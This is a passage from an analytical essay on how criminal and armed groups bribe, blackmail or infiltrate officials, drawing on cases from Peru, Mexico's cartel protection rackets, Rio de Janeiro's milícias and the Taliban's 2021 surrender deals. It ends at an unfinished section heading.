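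They also report that Montesinos tried blackmail after losing his post. In 2001, from a high-security prison, he demanded $700,000 from an electoral official to keep quiet about vote-rigging. He had a lawyer from the official's staff brought to his cell by force and set a 72-hour deadline. The lawyer went public, nobody paid, and the prison put Montesinos in isolation. He could make the demand because he had little left to lose, whereas a scandal while he was in office would have hurt him as much as the official. But he could no longer protect anyone who paid him or punish anyone who talked.

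The threat of exposure has worked even for people who could not threaten violence. In the German state of Hesse, an employee of the Christian Democratic Party allegedly embezzled a million marks. The party let him off and even took over some of his gambling debts, apparently because he knew about its illegal secret accounts. The press would have believed him because he was an insider, and the party could not call the police without revealing the accounts.

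When both sides can expose each other, the result is less predictable. Lambsdorff and Teksoz describe a bank director in Potsdam who got a prized building site through his tennis partner, a city housing official. In return, the bank gave the official an option to buy a mansion cheaply, but its head office cancelled it. Two friends of the official later used taped evidence to accuse the director of demanding money for loans, and he retaliated by revealing the deal over the site. The director went to prison for 30 months, and the official lost his job.

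### When exposure is enough

A secret works as a threat when its release would have consequences and would hurt the target more than the holder. Often the release has little effect. In Ukraine, a bodyguard's recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering the harassment of opponents brought thousands of demonstrators into the streets in 2000, but Kuchma waited them out. Peru's government was weaker than Kuchma's, after poor economic growth and a blatantly rigged election. The Kouri tape was also harder to deny than the accusations newspapers had printed for years, because people could see the money change hands.

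The holder of a secret also takes a risk by making the threat, because blackmail is a crime and a police chief or a judge can have the blackmailer arrested, or worse. An armed group can deter this, and it can frighten the victim out of confessing, the one act that makes the secret worthless. A group without arms has to stay anonymous or out of reach, or choose victims who can't risk any investigation. The Hesse employee was such a victim. An honest official isn't, unless the group can invent something believable about him, as in a smear campaign.

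A secret can be published only once. A gang that has beaten a policeman can threaten to beat him again, but a congressman whose tape has been on television has no further reason to obey. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a model by Steven Shavell and Kathryn Spier in which this limit helps the blackmailer. His victim might expect him to take the money and publish anyway, if publishing also pays. But publishing would end the payments, so a blackmailer who expects to keep collecting has a reason to stay quiet as long as the victim pays.

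Publishing one secret can still frighten other victims, much as punishing one official makes the next take the group's threats seriously. This works only if the group has more secrets and the first release doesn't lead investigators to them. Montesinos still had many unpublished secrets when he fell, but they had become evidence. More than 1,600 of his tapes went to a room in Peru's Congress, and judges gave dozens of the brothel films to the Catholic Church to return to the people in them.

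## Court cases and case histories of cartel protection in Mexico

Montesinos could hold judges and officers to their bargains partly because he had power over their careers. For several decades Mexican officials had comparable power over drug traffickers, and sold them permission to operate. Snyder and Durán Martínez (2009), in *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, date this protection racket from the 1940s to the late 1980s. They argue that it kept the drug trade fairly peaceful, and that Mexico's later violence grew partly out of reforms meant to reduce corruption.

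### What officials must be able to deliver

An official can sell protection to traffickers only if he can credibly threaten to enforce the law against them, and the stronger they are, the stronger the state behind him has to be. He must also be able to withhold enforcement and to keep other agencies from seizing a load he has been paid to ignore. If he can do both, he can also offer to enforce the law against a client's competitors.

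He also needs time in his post, so that he has future payments to lose and can learn the smuggling routes and which of his colleagues can be bribed.

In return for protection, the traffickers must pay regularly and stop their own men from shooting people in the street, because public violence brings pressure from journalists, nervous investors and foreign governments that can force officials to act. Peter Lupsha, a political scientist quoted by Snyder and Durán Martínez, adds that Mexican traffickers had to inform on anyone who dealt without permission, which gave the police arrests to show the Americans.

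Snyder and Durán Martínez then ask how many officials are selling protection in a given territory, and to how many groups.

| Sellers and buyers of protection | Officials' preference | Traffickers' preference | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, many groups | 1st | 4th | Moderate |
| Many officials, one group | 4th | 1st | Moderate |
| One official, one group | 2nd | 2nd | Low |
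| Many officials, many groups | 3rd | 3rd | High |

Officials like to have several clients because competition raises the price. Suppose that arresting a trafficker would earn a police chief a promotion worth 50 to him, and that the trafficker's business is worth 400. If he is the only trafficker in the district, he can offer 51, since the promotion is all the chief would otherwise get. If there are two such traffickers and the chief threatens to close down whichever pays less, each will bid towards 400. (This assumes that a lone trafficker can name the price. A policeman who names it himself, as in Lessing's model, could get more than 51 out of him.)

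The chief therefore shouldn't help one client destroy the other, even for a large fee, because the survivor would cut his payments to 51 as soon as he had no rival. The chief also has a reason to stop a war between his clients before one of them wins.

### One party and one federal police

Mexico under the PRI came closest to the top row of the table, with one seller of protection and many buyers. The country was formally federal, but the party's hierarchy ran through every state. A promise made in Mexico City could therefore be kept in Tijuana, where the governor belonged to the same party. Until 1996 the Attorney General's Office also ran its drug enforcement centrally and gave its field offices little power. Traffickers bought licences to operate from local politicians and police. Federal agencies, including the DFS, took part in the trade themselves.

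Weak electoral competition helped keep the protection deals secret. In Colombia, the scandal over the Cali cartel's money began when a losing presidential candidate produced recordings. Mexican politicians had little to gain from exposing the PRI's arrangements when the PRI was going to win anyway.

Officials had more power than traffickers in this period, under an arrangement that officials preferred and traffickers liked least. Traffickers killed competitors but had little need to frighten officials, who were already selling protection. An unarmed smuggler who paid on time and kept quiet could probably have bought the same protection, and might even have relied on the police to deal with his rivals. But he could have bought only what officials were willing to sell, and they could have arrested him whenever they needed an arrest.

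### How elections and reform broke the racket

The National Action Party (PAN), a conservative opposition party, won the governorship of Baja California in 1989, and other states followed. Police forces along a trafficker's route began answering to different parties. Lessing also blames this change for the end of dependable leniency.

To clean up the police, the government abolished the DFS in 1985, dismissed many corrupt officers and transferred others. From President Carlos Salinas's term (1988–94) onward, each new attorney general brought in his own team. According to Snyder and Durán Martínez, officials who did not know where they would be working the next year took as much as they could from each transaction. Bribery continued, but the purges made bribes less useful to the people paying them.

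In 1996 the Attorney General's Office divided the country among three new deputies, each in charge of a scattered set of states. A drug shipment travelling up the Pacific coast from Sinaloa through Sonora to Baja California now crossed from one deputy's territory into another's and back again. State governments and field offices gained power at the same time.

If a trafficker needs one official, and that official keeps his word nine times in ten, nine loads in ten get through. If he needs six such officials, only about 53 percent do. He pays six bribes and still loses almost half his loads, so armed guards start to look like good value. The Gulf cartel formed its first paramilitary group in 1997, a year after the reform. Guards hired to protect a shipment can also attack a rival's, and no official was still powerful enough to settle disputes between traffickers.

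Snyder and Durán Martínez add two causes on the traffickers' side. American pressure on the Caribbean routes pushed Colombian cocaine through Mexico, which brought in newcomers without local connections and made the trade far more profitable. Later, the arrest and extradition of cartel leaders weakened the chain of command, so even a boss who promised peace to an official might not have been able to impose it. In January 2007, for instance, Calderón extradited 15 prominent traffickers, including the leader of the Gulf cartel.

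### Was there really a central pact?

The main problem with this account is that Mexico's overall homicide rate fell in the 1990s, when the racket was falling apart and killings should have risen. Snyder and Durán Martínez reply that total homicides are a poor guide to drug killings. Drug killings made up about 20 percent of the national total in 2006 and 26 percent in 2007, when the share in individual states ranged from zero to 86 percent. Their point is fair, but no separate figures for drug killings exist for the 1990s, so the prediction remains untested.

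Homicide rates provide indirect evidence that one authority coordinated enforcement. If it did, neighbouring states should have had similar levels of violence, and the similarity should have faded once the authority lost control. Neighbouring states had similar homicide rates between 1981 and 1996, but the pattern disappeared from 1997. Baja California and Baja California Sur, both in the Tijuana cartel's territory, had similar rates until 1989 and then diverged sharply.

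Snyder and Durán Martínez call these results tentative, and the evidence may be even weaker than that. The most stable cluster of violent states before 1997 was in the south-west, around Oaxaca and Guerrero, and they attribute this cluster to political instability unrelated to drugs. If it produced much of the earlier pattern, its disappearance may be only weak evidence about drug protection.

There is also less evidence for a single national pact than the phrase "one protector" suggests. Snyder and Durán Martínez describe many separate deals with local politicians, policemen and federal agencies. A national party could have tolerated hundreds of such deals without anyone at the top coordinating them. The traffickers' shared origins may also be a simpler explanation for the peace. Luis Astorga, a historian of the Mexican drug trade whom Snyder and Durán Martínez cite, notes that many of the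 rival organizations came from the same root in Sinaloa, and people who have known each other for years may find it easier to settle disputes.

There is good evidence that officials sold protection to traffickers under the PRI, including the American grand-jury testimony that Lessing uses. The claim that a central agreement kept the whole trade peaceful is inferred from the fact that it was peaceful. The breakdown of these protection arrangements probably contributed to the later violence, but it coincided with the arrival of cocaine money, and the best-documented surge in killings came only after 2006, with Calderón's crackdown.

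### The verdict against García Luna

American courts have since produced a verdict, a guilty plea and an indictment that bear on who protected the Sinaloa cartel, and they carry very different weight as evidence. Jurors reach a verdict after the defence has cross-examined the witnesses. A defendant who pleads guilty admits his own crimes, but nobody tests what he says about other people. An indictment is an accusation that has not been tested at trial.

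In February 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Genaro García Luna of conspiring with the Sinaloa cartel to traffic cocaine. He had headed Mexico's federal investigative police from 2001 and was President Felipe Calderón's minister of public security from 2006 to 2012. In October 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. García Luna denied taking bribes. Prosecutors had no recording of a payment and relied heavily on traffickers who were cooperating with the government, which the defence repeatedly pointed out to the jury.

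*Co-Founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada Garcia, Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025) summarizes testimony from the trials of García Luna and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán about what officials did for the cartel when it paid them. Witnesses said that local policemen escorted drugs across Mexico, while other officials warned the cartel of military operations, sabotaged attempts to capture its leaders and advised it on investigations. The verdict against García Luna means the jurors were sure he had joined the conspiracy, though they may not have believed every account of a payment.

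The PRI had lost the presidency in 2000, so the case shows that protection at the top of the federal government outlived one-party rule. That protection was probably narrower than under the PRI, because a federal minister could restrain the federal police but had no authority over governors from other parties, their police forces or the army. Within his own domain he seems to have had more power than the people who paid him, since he could have sent thousands of armed officers against them.

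His conviction also changes our understanding of how Calderón's war on every cartel at once must have looked to its targets. A rival trafficker who believed the minister was on Sinaloa's payroll would have seen the raids as help for Sinaloa, and would have had little reason to expect better treatment for behaving peacefully.

### What Zambada admitted

Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada founded the Sinaloa cartel with Guzmán and stayed out of prison until July 2024. On August 25, 2025, he pleaded guilty in Brooklyn to racketeering and leading a continuing criminal enterprise. He admitted ordering murders. He also admitted that people working for him had bribed police, military commanders and politicians so that the cartel could "operate freely", according to Mexico News Daily's *What did Sinaloa Cartel leader ‘El Mayo’ Zambada confess to*. He did not name the officials.

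Prosecutors went further than he did. They said that he "controlled" corrupt officials, and that the cartel used murder and intimidation to stop law enforcers from doing their jobs. His admission establishes that his organization paid officials, but not that he controlled them. It is unusually good evidence of the bribes because it came from the man whose organization paid them, and it agrees with what cooperating witnesses had said at two trials.

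Zambada's case shows that protection could last. The charges against him cover 1989 to 2024, a period that includes the last years of PRI rule, two PAN presidents, the PRI's return and the rise of the left-wing party Morena. He must have had to bribe new officials repeatedly. If bribes had been reliable only under the old protection racket, he should have been in prison by the late 1990s.

A fellow trafficker eventually delivered Zambada to the Americans. CBS News' *Cartel boss Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada gets life in U.S. prison* (2026) reports that Zambada says he was kidnapped and flown to Texas. He blames one of Guzmán's sons. Since then, his followers and the sons' faction, known as the Chapitos, have been at war in Sinaloa. When he was sentenced to life in prison in July 2026, Zambada called for an end to the violence, according to AP's *Ex-Mexican drug lord Ismael ‘El Mayo’ Zambada denounces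 violence* (2026).

### The charges against Sinaloa's governor

In late April 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against the sitting governor of Sinaloa, Rubén Rocha Moya, and nine other current and former officials. According to *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the other nine are a senator who had been the state's secretary general, the mayor of Culiacán (the state capital), a deputy attorney general, former ministers of finance and public security, and four former police chiefs or commanders. All ten are charged with conspiring to import drugs into the United States and with weapons offences. Their conduct as described in the next four paragraphs is alleged, and they are presumed innocent.

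Prosecutors say the Chapitos helped Rocha Moya win the 2021 election, partly by kidnapping and intimidating his rivals. They allege that he met with the Chapitos before and after taking office that November, promised to protect their drug business, and then let them operate with impunity.

Other defendants allegedly received salaries. The deputy attorney general, Dámaso Castro Zaavedra, is said to have taken about $11,000 a month to shield members of the Chapitos from arrest and warn them of U.S.-supported operations. Juan Valenzuela Millán, a commander in Culiacán's municipal police, allegedly received a little over $1,600 a month and let the Chapitos use his officers for arrests, kidnappings and murders. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 he helped them kidnap an informant of the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and a relative of the informant, whom the Chapitos then had tortured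 and killed. If convicted on that charge, he faces a mandatory life sentence.

The alleged payments are small for such services, at $132,000 a year to Castro and about $19,000 to Valenzuela. PBS reported that Zambada told the court the cartel made hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Valenzuela, a commander who allegedly helped with a kidnapping while receiving $1,600 a month, seems to fit Lessing's coerced peace, in which policemen cooperate out of fear, though he may just have had few scruples or been earning well by local standards. Prosecutors say the ten defendants together received millions, so these two payments may not be typical.

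In the governor's alleged bargain, the Chapitos threatened the people running against him, rather than the governor himself, and he protected the group in return for help winning office. A group with no gunmen could have given him campaign money, as the Cali cartel gave Samper, but it could not have made his opponents disappear during the campaign. If the charge is true, the traffickers had power over him from the start, since they had helped to choose the man who was meant to police them and could presumably do the same for his successor.

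The defendants' alleged loyalty to one faction supports the same conclusion. Snyder and Durán Martínez would expect that officials with a free choice would sell protection to several groups at once and keep the price up. However, the Chapitos and Zambada's men were still partners in 2021, so an official who worked closely with the Chapitos had not necessarily sided against Zambada.

Zambada had linked the governor to the cartel before the Americans did. In a letter his lawyer released in August 2024, he said he was on his way to help settle a dispute between Rocha Moya and another Sinaloa politician, Héctor Cuén, when kidnappers seized him. A drug lord who mediates between politicians has much more standing than one who pays them for permission to operate. Rocha Moya denied any such meeting, and Cuén was murdered on the day of the kidnapping.

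### Rocha Moya's denial and Mexico's response

Rocha Moya denied wrongdoing and called the charges a political attack. He took leave in early May, saying he wanted to cooperate with a Mexican investigation without relying on his official immunity. The mayor of Culiacán and the deputy attorney general also stepped down, and two former senior state officials surrendered to US authorities, according to ABC News' *Mexican governor indicted by the US seeks leave again* (2026). If either testifies, prosecutors may gain a witness from inside the state government.

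President Sheinbaum denied protecting Rocha Moya, but she refused to arrest or extradite the defendants without credible evidence and said any trial should take place in Mexico. In July the federal prosecutor's office called the American evidence insufficient (Mendoza, *La FGR lanza nuevo señalamiento contra Estados Unidos por el caso Rocha*, 2026). The foreign ministry had also complained to Washington that publishing the defendants' names could endanger the arrests Washington was requesting and violate due process (Aristegui Noticias, *México reclamó a EE.UU. que la difusión de cargos contra Rocha Moya*, 2026).

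Both governments have political reasons for their positions. President Trump has repeatedly offered American military help and says that cartels control Mexico, and the indictment of a governor helps him argue this. Sheinbaum leads Morena, Rocha Moya's party, and many of its supporters are suspicious of American intervention. Neither the charges nor the refusal to act on them can therefore substitute for evidence heard in court.

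On Friday, August 21, Rocha Moya announced that he was returning to office because Mexican prosecutors had found no evidence against him. Morena's governors, senators and congressional leaders immediately turned against him, and Sheinbaum wrote that no personal interest could come before the nation's. By Saturday evening he had asked for indefinite leave. Even if the Chapitos had influence over him, the national party could still force him out in a day and a half. The PRI had similar discipline when its officials could make promises that held across the country. No public evidence suggests that anyone in Morena's leadership is using this discipline to sell protection, but Snyder and Durán Martínez's theory implies that a dominant party makes it easier to do so.

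The investigation in Mexico was still open in late November. The attorney general, Ernestina Godoy, said her office was investigating all ten officials and had summoned them, and that Washington had not yet sent an extradition request with the required evidence (Izquierdo, 2026, *Caso Rubén Rocha Moya*). On December 1 Sheinbaum repeated that any extradition must rest on proof (El Imparcial, 2026, *Sheinbaum descarta responder a exjefe de la DEA*). Four days later Derek Maltz, a former head of the DEA, was publicly demanding that Mexico detain the governor and promising him a very fair trial (Hernández, 2026, *Ex director de la DEA pide a México detener a Rocha Moya*). Rocha Moya was still on leave, and neither country had arrested or tried him.

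## Field studies and inquiries on Rio de Janeiro's milícias

American prosecutors say traffickers in Sinaloa paid a police commander so that they could use his officers. Police officers founded Rio de Janeiro's milícias and still run many of them, so Rio is a good place to study whether a group whose members already hold public jobs still needs to bribe or threaten anyone.

### From vigilantes to tax collectors

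Hidalgo and Lessing (2014), in *Endogenous State Weakness*, trace the milícias to the 1980s, when policemen from Rio das Pedras, a favela in the thinly populated west of the city, drove out drug dealers, apparently at the request of local businessmen. Few other places copied Rio das Pedras until about 2002. Over the next four years, groups of serving and retired policemen, firefighters and prison guards took over favelas across the city. Brazilian firefighters count as military personnel and can get military-grade firearms. The groups presented themselves as a "Blue Command" that freed people from the city's best-known drug gang, the Comando Vermelho (Red Command). The mayor, César Maia, thought them "a much smaller problem" than the traffickers.

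But a state inquiry in 2008 found that drug gangs had never controlled most of the areas the milícias took. Many were outlying neighbourhoods, too far from middle-class buyers to interest a drug gang. A milícia can make money there because its customers are the residents. Hidalgo and Lessing summarize the inquiry's data on 119 communities:

| What the milícia did, or who belonged to it | Share of communities |
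|---|---|
| Taxed households | 90% |
| Taxed businesses | 85% |
| Forced residents to buy its cooking gas | 76% |
| Forced residents to buy its pirated cable television | 76% |
| Included military police | 86% |
| Included civil police | 52% |
| Included firefighters | 25% |

Milícias also charged the operators of unlicensed minibuses, which many residents rely on. One leader explained that members decide while planning an invasion who will get the transport tax and who will get gas or cable. Some milícias left favelas that didn't bring in enough revenue. Cano and Iooty's (2008) interviews with residents, in *Milícias no Rio de Janeiro*, also suggest that the groups mainly wanted money.

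### The 2008 inquiry

Marcelo Freixo, a left-wing state deputy, asked for an inquiry into the milícias in February 2007, but their sympathizers in the state legislature (Alerj) kept blocking it. They gave way in 2008, after a milícia kidnapped and tortured reporters from the newspaper O Dia. The inquiry's report, Alerj's *Relatório Final da Comissão Parlamentar de Inquérito* (2008), lists 25 meetings and 1,162 complaints to a hotline about milícias. According to Brasil de Fato, the commission recommended charges against 225 politicians, policemen, firefighters, prison guards and civilians.

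Hidalgo and Lessing describe how the milícias had used their seats. By custom, state and city legislators could suggest police commanders for their districts, and two milícia leaders said on a recorded call that controlling these appointments was a "priority" once they won office. In October 2007 Natalino Guimarães, a deputy suspected of leading a milícia, introduced a bill to give groups of off-duty and retired policemen the same legal protection as the police. It passed by a large majority, but the governor vetoed it. In 2008, when police arrested Álvaro Lins, a deputy and former head of the civil police, 40 of the 70 deputies voted within days to release him.

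The inquiry led to hundreds of arrests, but it did not break the milícias. That autumn Carmen Guimarães, a councillor's daughter, won a city council seat while in prison. The state's pacification policy also largely spared the milícias, since only one of the 257 favela areas it retook had belonged to one. A former security official told Hidalgo and Lessing that the aim was to reduce shootouts, and that milícias "don't confront the police". This was another case of conditional repression, and it favored the milícias because their members had no reason to shoot at colleagues in the police.

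In *No Sapatinho*, Fundação Heinrich Böll's follow-up field study covering the years to 2011, Ignacio Cano and Thais Duarte concluded that the milícias had become more discreet and were earning less. Ten years later the milícias were earning more than ever, according to Fundação Heinrich Böll (2021).

### Turning a neighbourhood into votes

Hidalgo and Lessing tested whether milícias deliver votes. Police candidates might do well in milícia areas only because residents worry about crime, so the researchers compared changes over time rather than neighbourhoods at one moment. They used polling-station results from the 1998, 2002 and 2006 state elections. Researchers from another project had visited all 965 of the city's recognized favelas and asked residents who controlled them in each year from 2005. Milícias controlled 187. Hidalgo and Lessing counted a polling station as under milícia influence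 if it was within a kilometre of one of these favelas, as 244 of the 1,256 stations were.

The main test excluded the west of the city, where milícias had arrived too early for a clean before-and-after comparison, and gave more weight to the ordinary areas that most resembled the milícia areas in income, education and earlier voting. Between 1998 and 2002, before the milícias spread, the vote share of candidates from the police, fire service and military changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Between 2002 and 2006, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points in ordinary areas and about 3 points in milícia areas. The 2.2-point difference is the estimated effect of milícia control, which is large given that the median share for such candidates in 2002 was about 3.5 percent.

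The direction of the estimate is more certain than its size. The estimate falls from 2.2 points to 1.3 if the inquiry's list of milícia areas replaces the residents' answers, and to 1.2 without the weighting. Without the weighting, the two groups of areas were already diverging before 2006, so the result depends on how well the weights correct for that. Hidalgo and Lessing point out that 2.2 points is four times the median vote of a winning candidate. The comparison is misleading because candidates compete across the whole state, whereas the 2.2 points are a gain only near milícia favelas, shared among all the police-linked candidates.

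Their data can't show why people voted as they did. Police found one milícia threatening to throw residents out of their homes if they didn't support its candidate. The ballot is secret, but residents with even a slight doubt about that may not have wanted to risk losing their homes. Milícias also kept rival candidates out, which matters in Brazil because dozens of candidates share a few minutes of television time and have to campaign in person. Some residents may have been grateful for order, though this is less likely in places that had no drug gang before the milícia arrived.

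Pantaleão and Montini argue that milícias hold territory partly through political alliances, in which they supply concentrated blocs of votes. The votes may also help the groups grow.

### How much of Rio the milícias control

Geni, a university research group, and Fogo Cruzado, an institute that tracks shootings, produced the best-known maps. For 2019, they screened 38,887 calls to a crime hotline and kept 10,206, Brasil de Fato reported. A later edition, *Mapa Histórico dos Grupos Armados do Rio de Janeiro* (Hirata and Couto, 2024), covers the groups over time across the metropolitan region.

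| Period | Milícias' share of all territory under armed groups |
|---|---|
| 2006–08 | 23.7% |
| 2021 | 49.9% |
| 2023 | 38.9% |

Brasil de Fato gives the first two figures as 53 and 256 square kilometres. By 2021, more than four fifths of the milícias' territory was in ordinary neighbourhoods instead of favelas. Abdala (2024) reported for Brazil's public news agency that the milícias then lost 19.3 percent of their area in a single year, and that the Comando Vermelho overtook them with 51.9 percent of the total.

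These numbers depend heavily on method. The map for 2019 showed milícias controlling 58.6 percent of the city, or roughly 700 of its about 1,200 square kilometres. That is nearly three times the area that the later map shows them controlling in the entire metropolitan region in 2021. The hotline also receives reports only from people who dare to call, and someone whose local milícia consists of policemen may well doubt that the call will stay anonymous. A map has to assign each area to one group or none. The ethnographic fieldwork for Fundação Heinrich Böll's *Milícias, facções e precariedade* (2023), which covered six parts of the city, aimed instead to describe the different ways armed groups control the places they hold.

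### The murder of Marielle Franco

On March 14, 2018, Ronnie Lessa, a former member of the military police's elite unit, shot and killed Marielle Franco, a city councillor from Freixo's party, and her driver, Anderson Gomes. An aide in their car survived. A Rio jury convicted Lessa and his driver, Élcio Queiroz, in October 2024. By then both had become cooperating witnesses, and Lessa had told investigators who hired him.

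Lessa's account appears at length in a Supreme Court opinion on one of the appeals, Moraes (2026), in *Sétimos Emb.Decl. na Ação Penal 2.434*. He said that a policeman friend had brought him the offer in 2017 on behalf of two brothers, Domingos and Chiquinho Brazão. Domingos had been a state deputy, and Chiquinho sat on the city council with Franco. He said the killers would receive one of two planned illegal subdivisions, which had 500 lots each and were worth 100 million reais together. By Lessa's account, Domingos called Franco an obstacle because she was urging community leaders not to join new milícia subdivisions, which he knew from a milícia member he had planted in her party. According to Lessa, when his side worried about the investigation, Domingos said that Rivaldo Barbosa, a senior police chief, "is ours".

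On February 25, 2026, a panel of the Supreme Court unanimously convicted all five defendants. The court had jurisdiction because Chiquinho had since become a federal deputy.

| Defendant | Public post | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Domingos Brazão | State deputy, then member of the state audit court | 76 years, 3 months |
| Chiquinho Brazão | City councillor, then federal deputy | 76 years, 3 months |
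| Ronald Pereira | Military police officer | 56 years |
| Rivaldo Barbosa | Head of the civil police | 18 years |
| Robson Calixto Fonseca | Military policeman, then aide to Domingos | 9 years |

MPF's *Sustentação Oral* shows that prosecutors had also charged Barbosa with the murders, but the court convicted him of taking bribes and obstructing justice, according to MercoPress (2026). Crítica's *Caso Marielle* (2026) reports that the convictions became final on July 13, when Justice Alexandre de Moraes dismissed a last appeal as a delaying tactic and ordered the sentences to begin. Chiquinho is serving his sentence at home because of his health.

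The defence called the gunmen's testimony uncorroborated, according to Particle.news' *Brazil's Supreme Court Jails Brazão Brothers for Ordering Marielle Franco’s 2018 Murder*. The evidence Moraes quotes for the conversations about the murder is mostly Lessa's word. The evidence about the brothers' business and politics is much stronger. A police estimate of what the lots would be worth matched Lessa's figures. Domingos's company had paid 110,000 reais for half of a plot the city valued at 7.1 million. An electrician and a domestic worker had won title to it in court by claiming long possession. Their lawyer had a job in Domingos's office at the audit court, and in another such claim he had called his own clients from similar cases as witnesses. Domingos replied that the purchase was lawful and that the 2008 inquiry had not accused him of anything.

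According to the inquiry's list of correspondence, Domingos's office asked the commission in October 2008 for recordings of all its hearings. Other politicians under suspicion had asked for recordings of some hearings. The list also includes a complaint that the commission had forwarded a month earlier to an undersecretary of security named Rivaldo Barbosa, apparently the man the court has now convicted.

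The judgment also describes how milícias delivered votes. Milícia leaders decided which politicians could campaign in their areas. Domingos won the most votes for state deputy in his part of western Rio in 2010 and 2014, and Chiquinho did the same for the city council in 2012 and 2016. A witness testified that milícia members used violence against people who promoted rival candidates. In return, the mother of a milícia leader's daughter got a post in the state legislature.

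### Recent cases against politicians

Two recent cases concern milícias. In October 2026 federal police arrested Márcio Canella, a newly elected deputy, over alleged ties to an armed group that used a chain of petrol stations (Freitas, 2026, *Quem é Márcio Canella, deputado eleito preso pela PF*). On December 2 police arrested several policemen and the councillor who won the most votes in Nova Iguaçu, a city outside Rio (Villela, 2026, *Vereador mais votado e policiais são presos por ligação com milícia*). Prosecutors have charged 25 people in the Nova Iguaçu case (Cunha, 2026, *MPRJ busca vereador e policiais em operação contra milícia*). Neither Canella nor the councillor has been tried.

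Accusations against state deputies have mostly concerned drug gangs. Police arrested the deputy known as TH Joias in September 2025 on suspicion of working for the Comando Vermelho. Investigators then accused the legislature's president, Rodrigo Bacellar, of leaking an operation against the gang, and Moraes ordered his arrest (Victor 2026, *No centro da crise do Rio, Alerj tem sede asséptica*). In June 2026 police searched properties in an investigation of another deputy, Val Ceasa, over suspected links to a rival gang, the Terceiro Comando Puro (Freire 2026, *Deputado estadual é alvo de mandados de busca e apreensão*). Victor also quotes a Supreme Court justice who said the head of the federal police had told him that 32 or 34 deputies took monthly payments from the illegal lottery. This is hearsay, and the lottery bosses are separate from both the milícias and the drug gangs.

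If the charge against Bacellar is true, the Comando Vermelho had to find a politician who would warn it of a raid, whereas a milícia with members in the local police station would often have learned of the raid from them.

### Does membership replace bribery and threats?

Rank-and-file police who earn a share of a milícia's gas and cable money generally don't need bribes to ignore the people collecting it, and are unlikely to betray them because they would lose their income and expose themselves. A drug gang has to bribe police month after month to be left alone.

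But membership helps only in the offices where a group has members. The Brazão brothers had seats of their own and policemen working for them, and according to the court the head of the civil police still took bribes. Milícias have also threatened officials they could not recruit. In 2011 police uncovered a plan to kill Freixo and the woman who then headed the civil police, and arrested a city councillor, André Ferreira da Silva, as the alleged leader of the group behind it (IHU 2011). The 2008 commission had summoned Silva to testify. According to the court, Franco could not be bought either, and the judges thought the brothers killed her partly to frighten other politicians.

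The state gives milícia members much that an outside group would have to pay for. Hidalgo and Lessing list military training, weapons, intelligence and practice in moving armed men around a city. Members who are police officers can also raid competitors lawfully, and in some cases police operations drove traffickers out of a favela shortly before a milícia moved in. Outsiders can buy some of these things, and milícias may sometimes buy weapons too. In August 2026 prosecutors accused two military policemen of supplying guns and arranging purchases for both a milícia and the Terceiro Comando Puro, according to *PMs são presos por envolvimento com milícia de Curicica e TCP* (Cunha, 2026).

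A group unable to use violence could still do some of what the milícias do. It could get its people hired as clerks, aides or policemen. It could also mislead a judge, as the lawyer who won the title to the Brazão plot seems to have done without bribes or threats. But it could not tax residents or keep rival candidates away, and the milícias get most of their money and votes from doing so.

Infiltration also depends on how closely the state watches its own employees. São Paulo has a drug gang as powerful as Rio's and a similar history of police violence, but no comparable police-led armed groups. CDDRL's *Organizing from Within*, a summary of Pellegrino's research, attributes the difference to reforms in the 1990s and early 2000s. São Paulo tightened the rules on the use of force and held officers to account, while Rio kept giving its police more power without much oversight.

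## Reports on the Taliban's surrender deals with Afghan officials

Many members of Rio's milícias were already policemen, so the groups had little need to win the police over. The Taliban, who had fought the Afghan government since losing power in 2001, had to get soldiers, police chiefs and governors to hand over the places they were defending. Most of these men lost their jobs by surrendering, which makes the deals a borderline case of co-optation. But a commander who orders his men to leave their weapons behind is using his authority to help the enemy, even if he does it only once.

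### From villages to provincial capitals

On February 29, 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. American troops would leave within 14 months, and the two sides would stop attacking each other, but the Taliban could keep attacking the Afghan army and police.

At about the same time, the Taliban began approaching some of the government's lowest-ranking officials in rural villages, according to The Washington Post's *Afghanistan's military collapse* (2021). Afghan officials often described the resulting deals as cease-fires, but an Afghan officer and an American official told the newspaper that the Taliban were offering money in exchange for weapons. Over the next year and a half, the meetings moved up to districts and then to provincial capitals. Some local agreements were older. *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* (Ruttig and Sadat, 2021)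 describes one that elders brokered in 2018 in Lezha Mangal, a southeastern district. The government dismantled all its security posts outside the district centre, and the fighting stopped.

For more than a year, these deals shifted little territory. On April 14, 2021, President Joe Biden announced that all American troops would leave. The final withdrawal began on May 1, when the Afghan government still held all 34 provincial capitals and all but about 30 district centres. Clark (2021), in *Menace, Negotiation, Attack*, written for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, counts 197 more district centres that the Taliban had captured and kept by July 14. This brought their total to 229, a little over half of all district centres. Long War Journal (2021) found at least ten districts that had passed from government to Taliban control without ever appearing on its list of contested districts.

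The first provincial capital, Zaranj, fell to the Taliban on August 6, 2021. By August 15 the Taliban held Kabul and every other provincial capital except Panjshir's. *Afghanistan's Conflict in 2021 (1)* (van Bijlert, 2021) compiles 42 interviews from 26 provinces, in which residents and former officials describe how their areas changed hands.

| Place | Date in 2021 | How it fell, according to interviewees |
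|---|---|---|
| Lash-e Juwayn (district) | June 13 | Two nights of fighting and no negotiation |
| Baraki Barak (district) | June 29 | A deal with the local government, after years of attacks |
| Kunduz (capital) | August 8 | Taken by force |
| Qala-e Naw (capital) | August 12 | Days of fighting, then officials asked for time and surrendered |
| Feroz Koh (capital) | August 13 | The governor, army commander and intelligence chief had met the Taliban the day before and agreed to give up the city |
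| Gardez (capital) | August 14 | Officials withdrew to an army base, and elders talked the intelligence service into giving up |
| Nili (capital) | August 14 | Businessmen and elders asked officials to hand it over |

### What the Taliban offered

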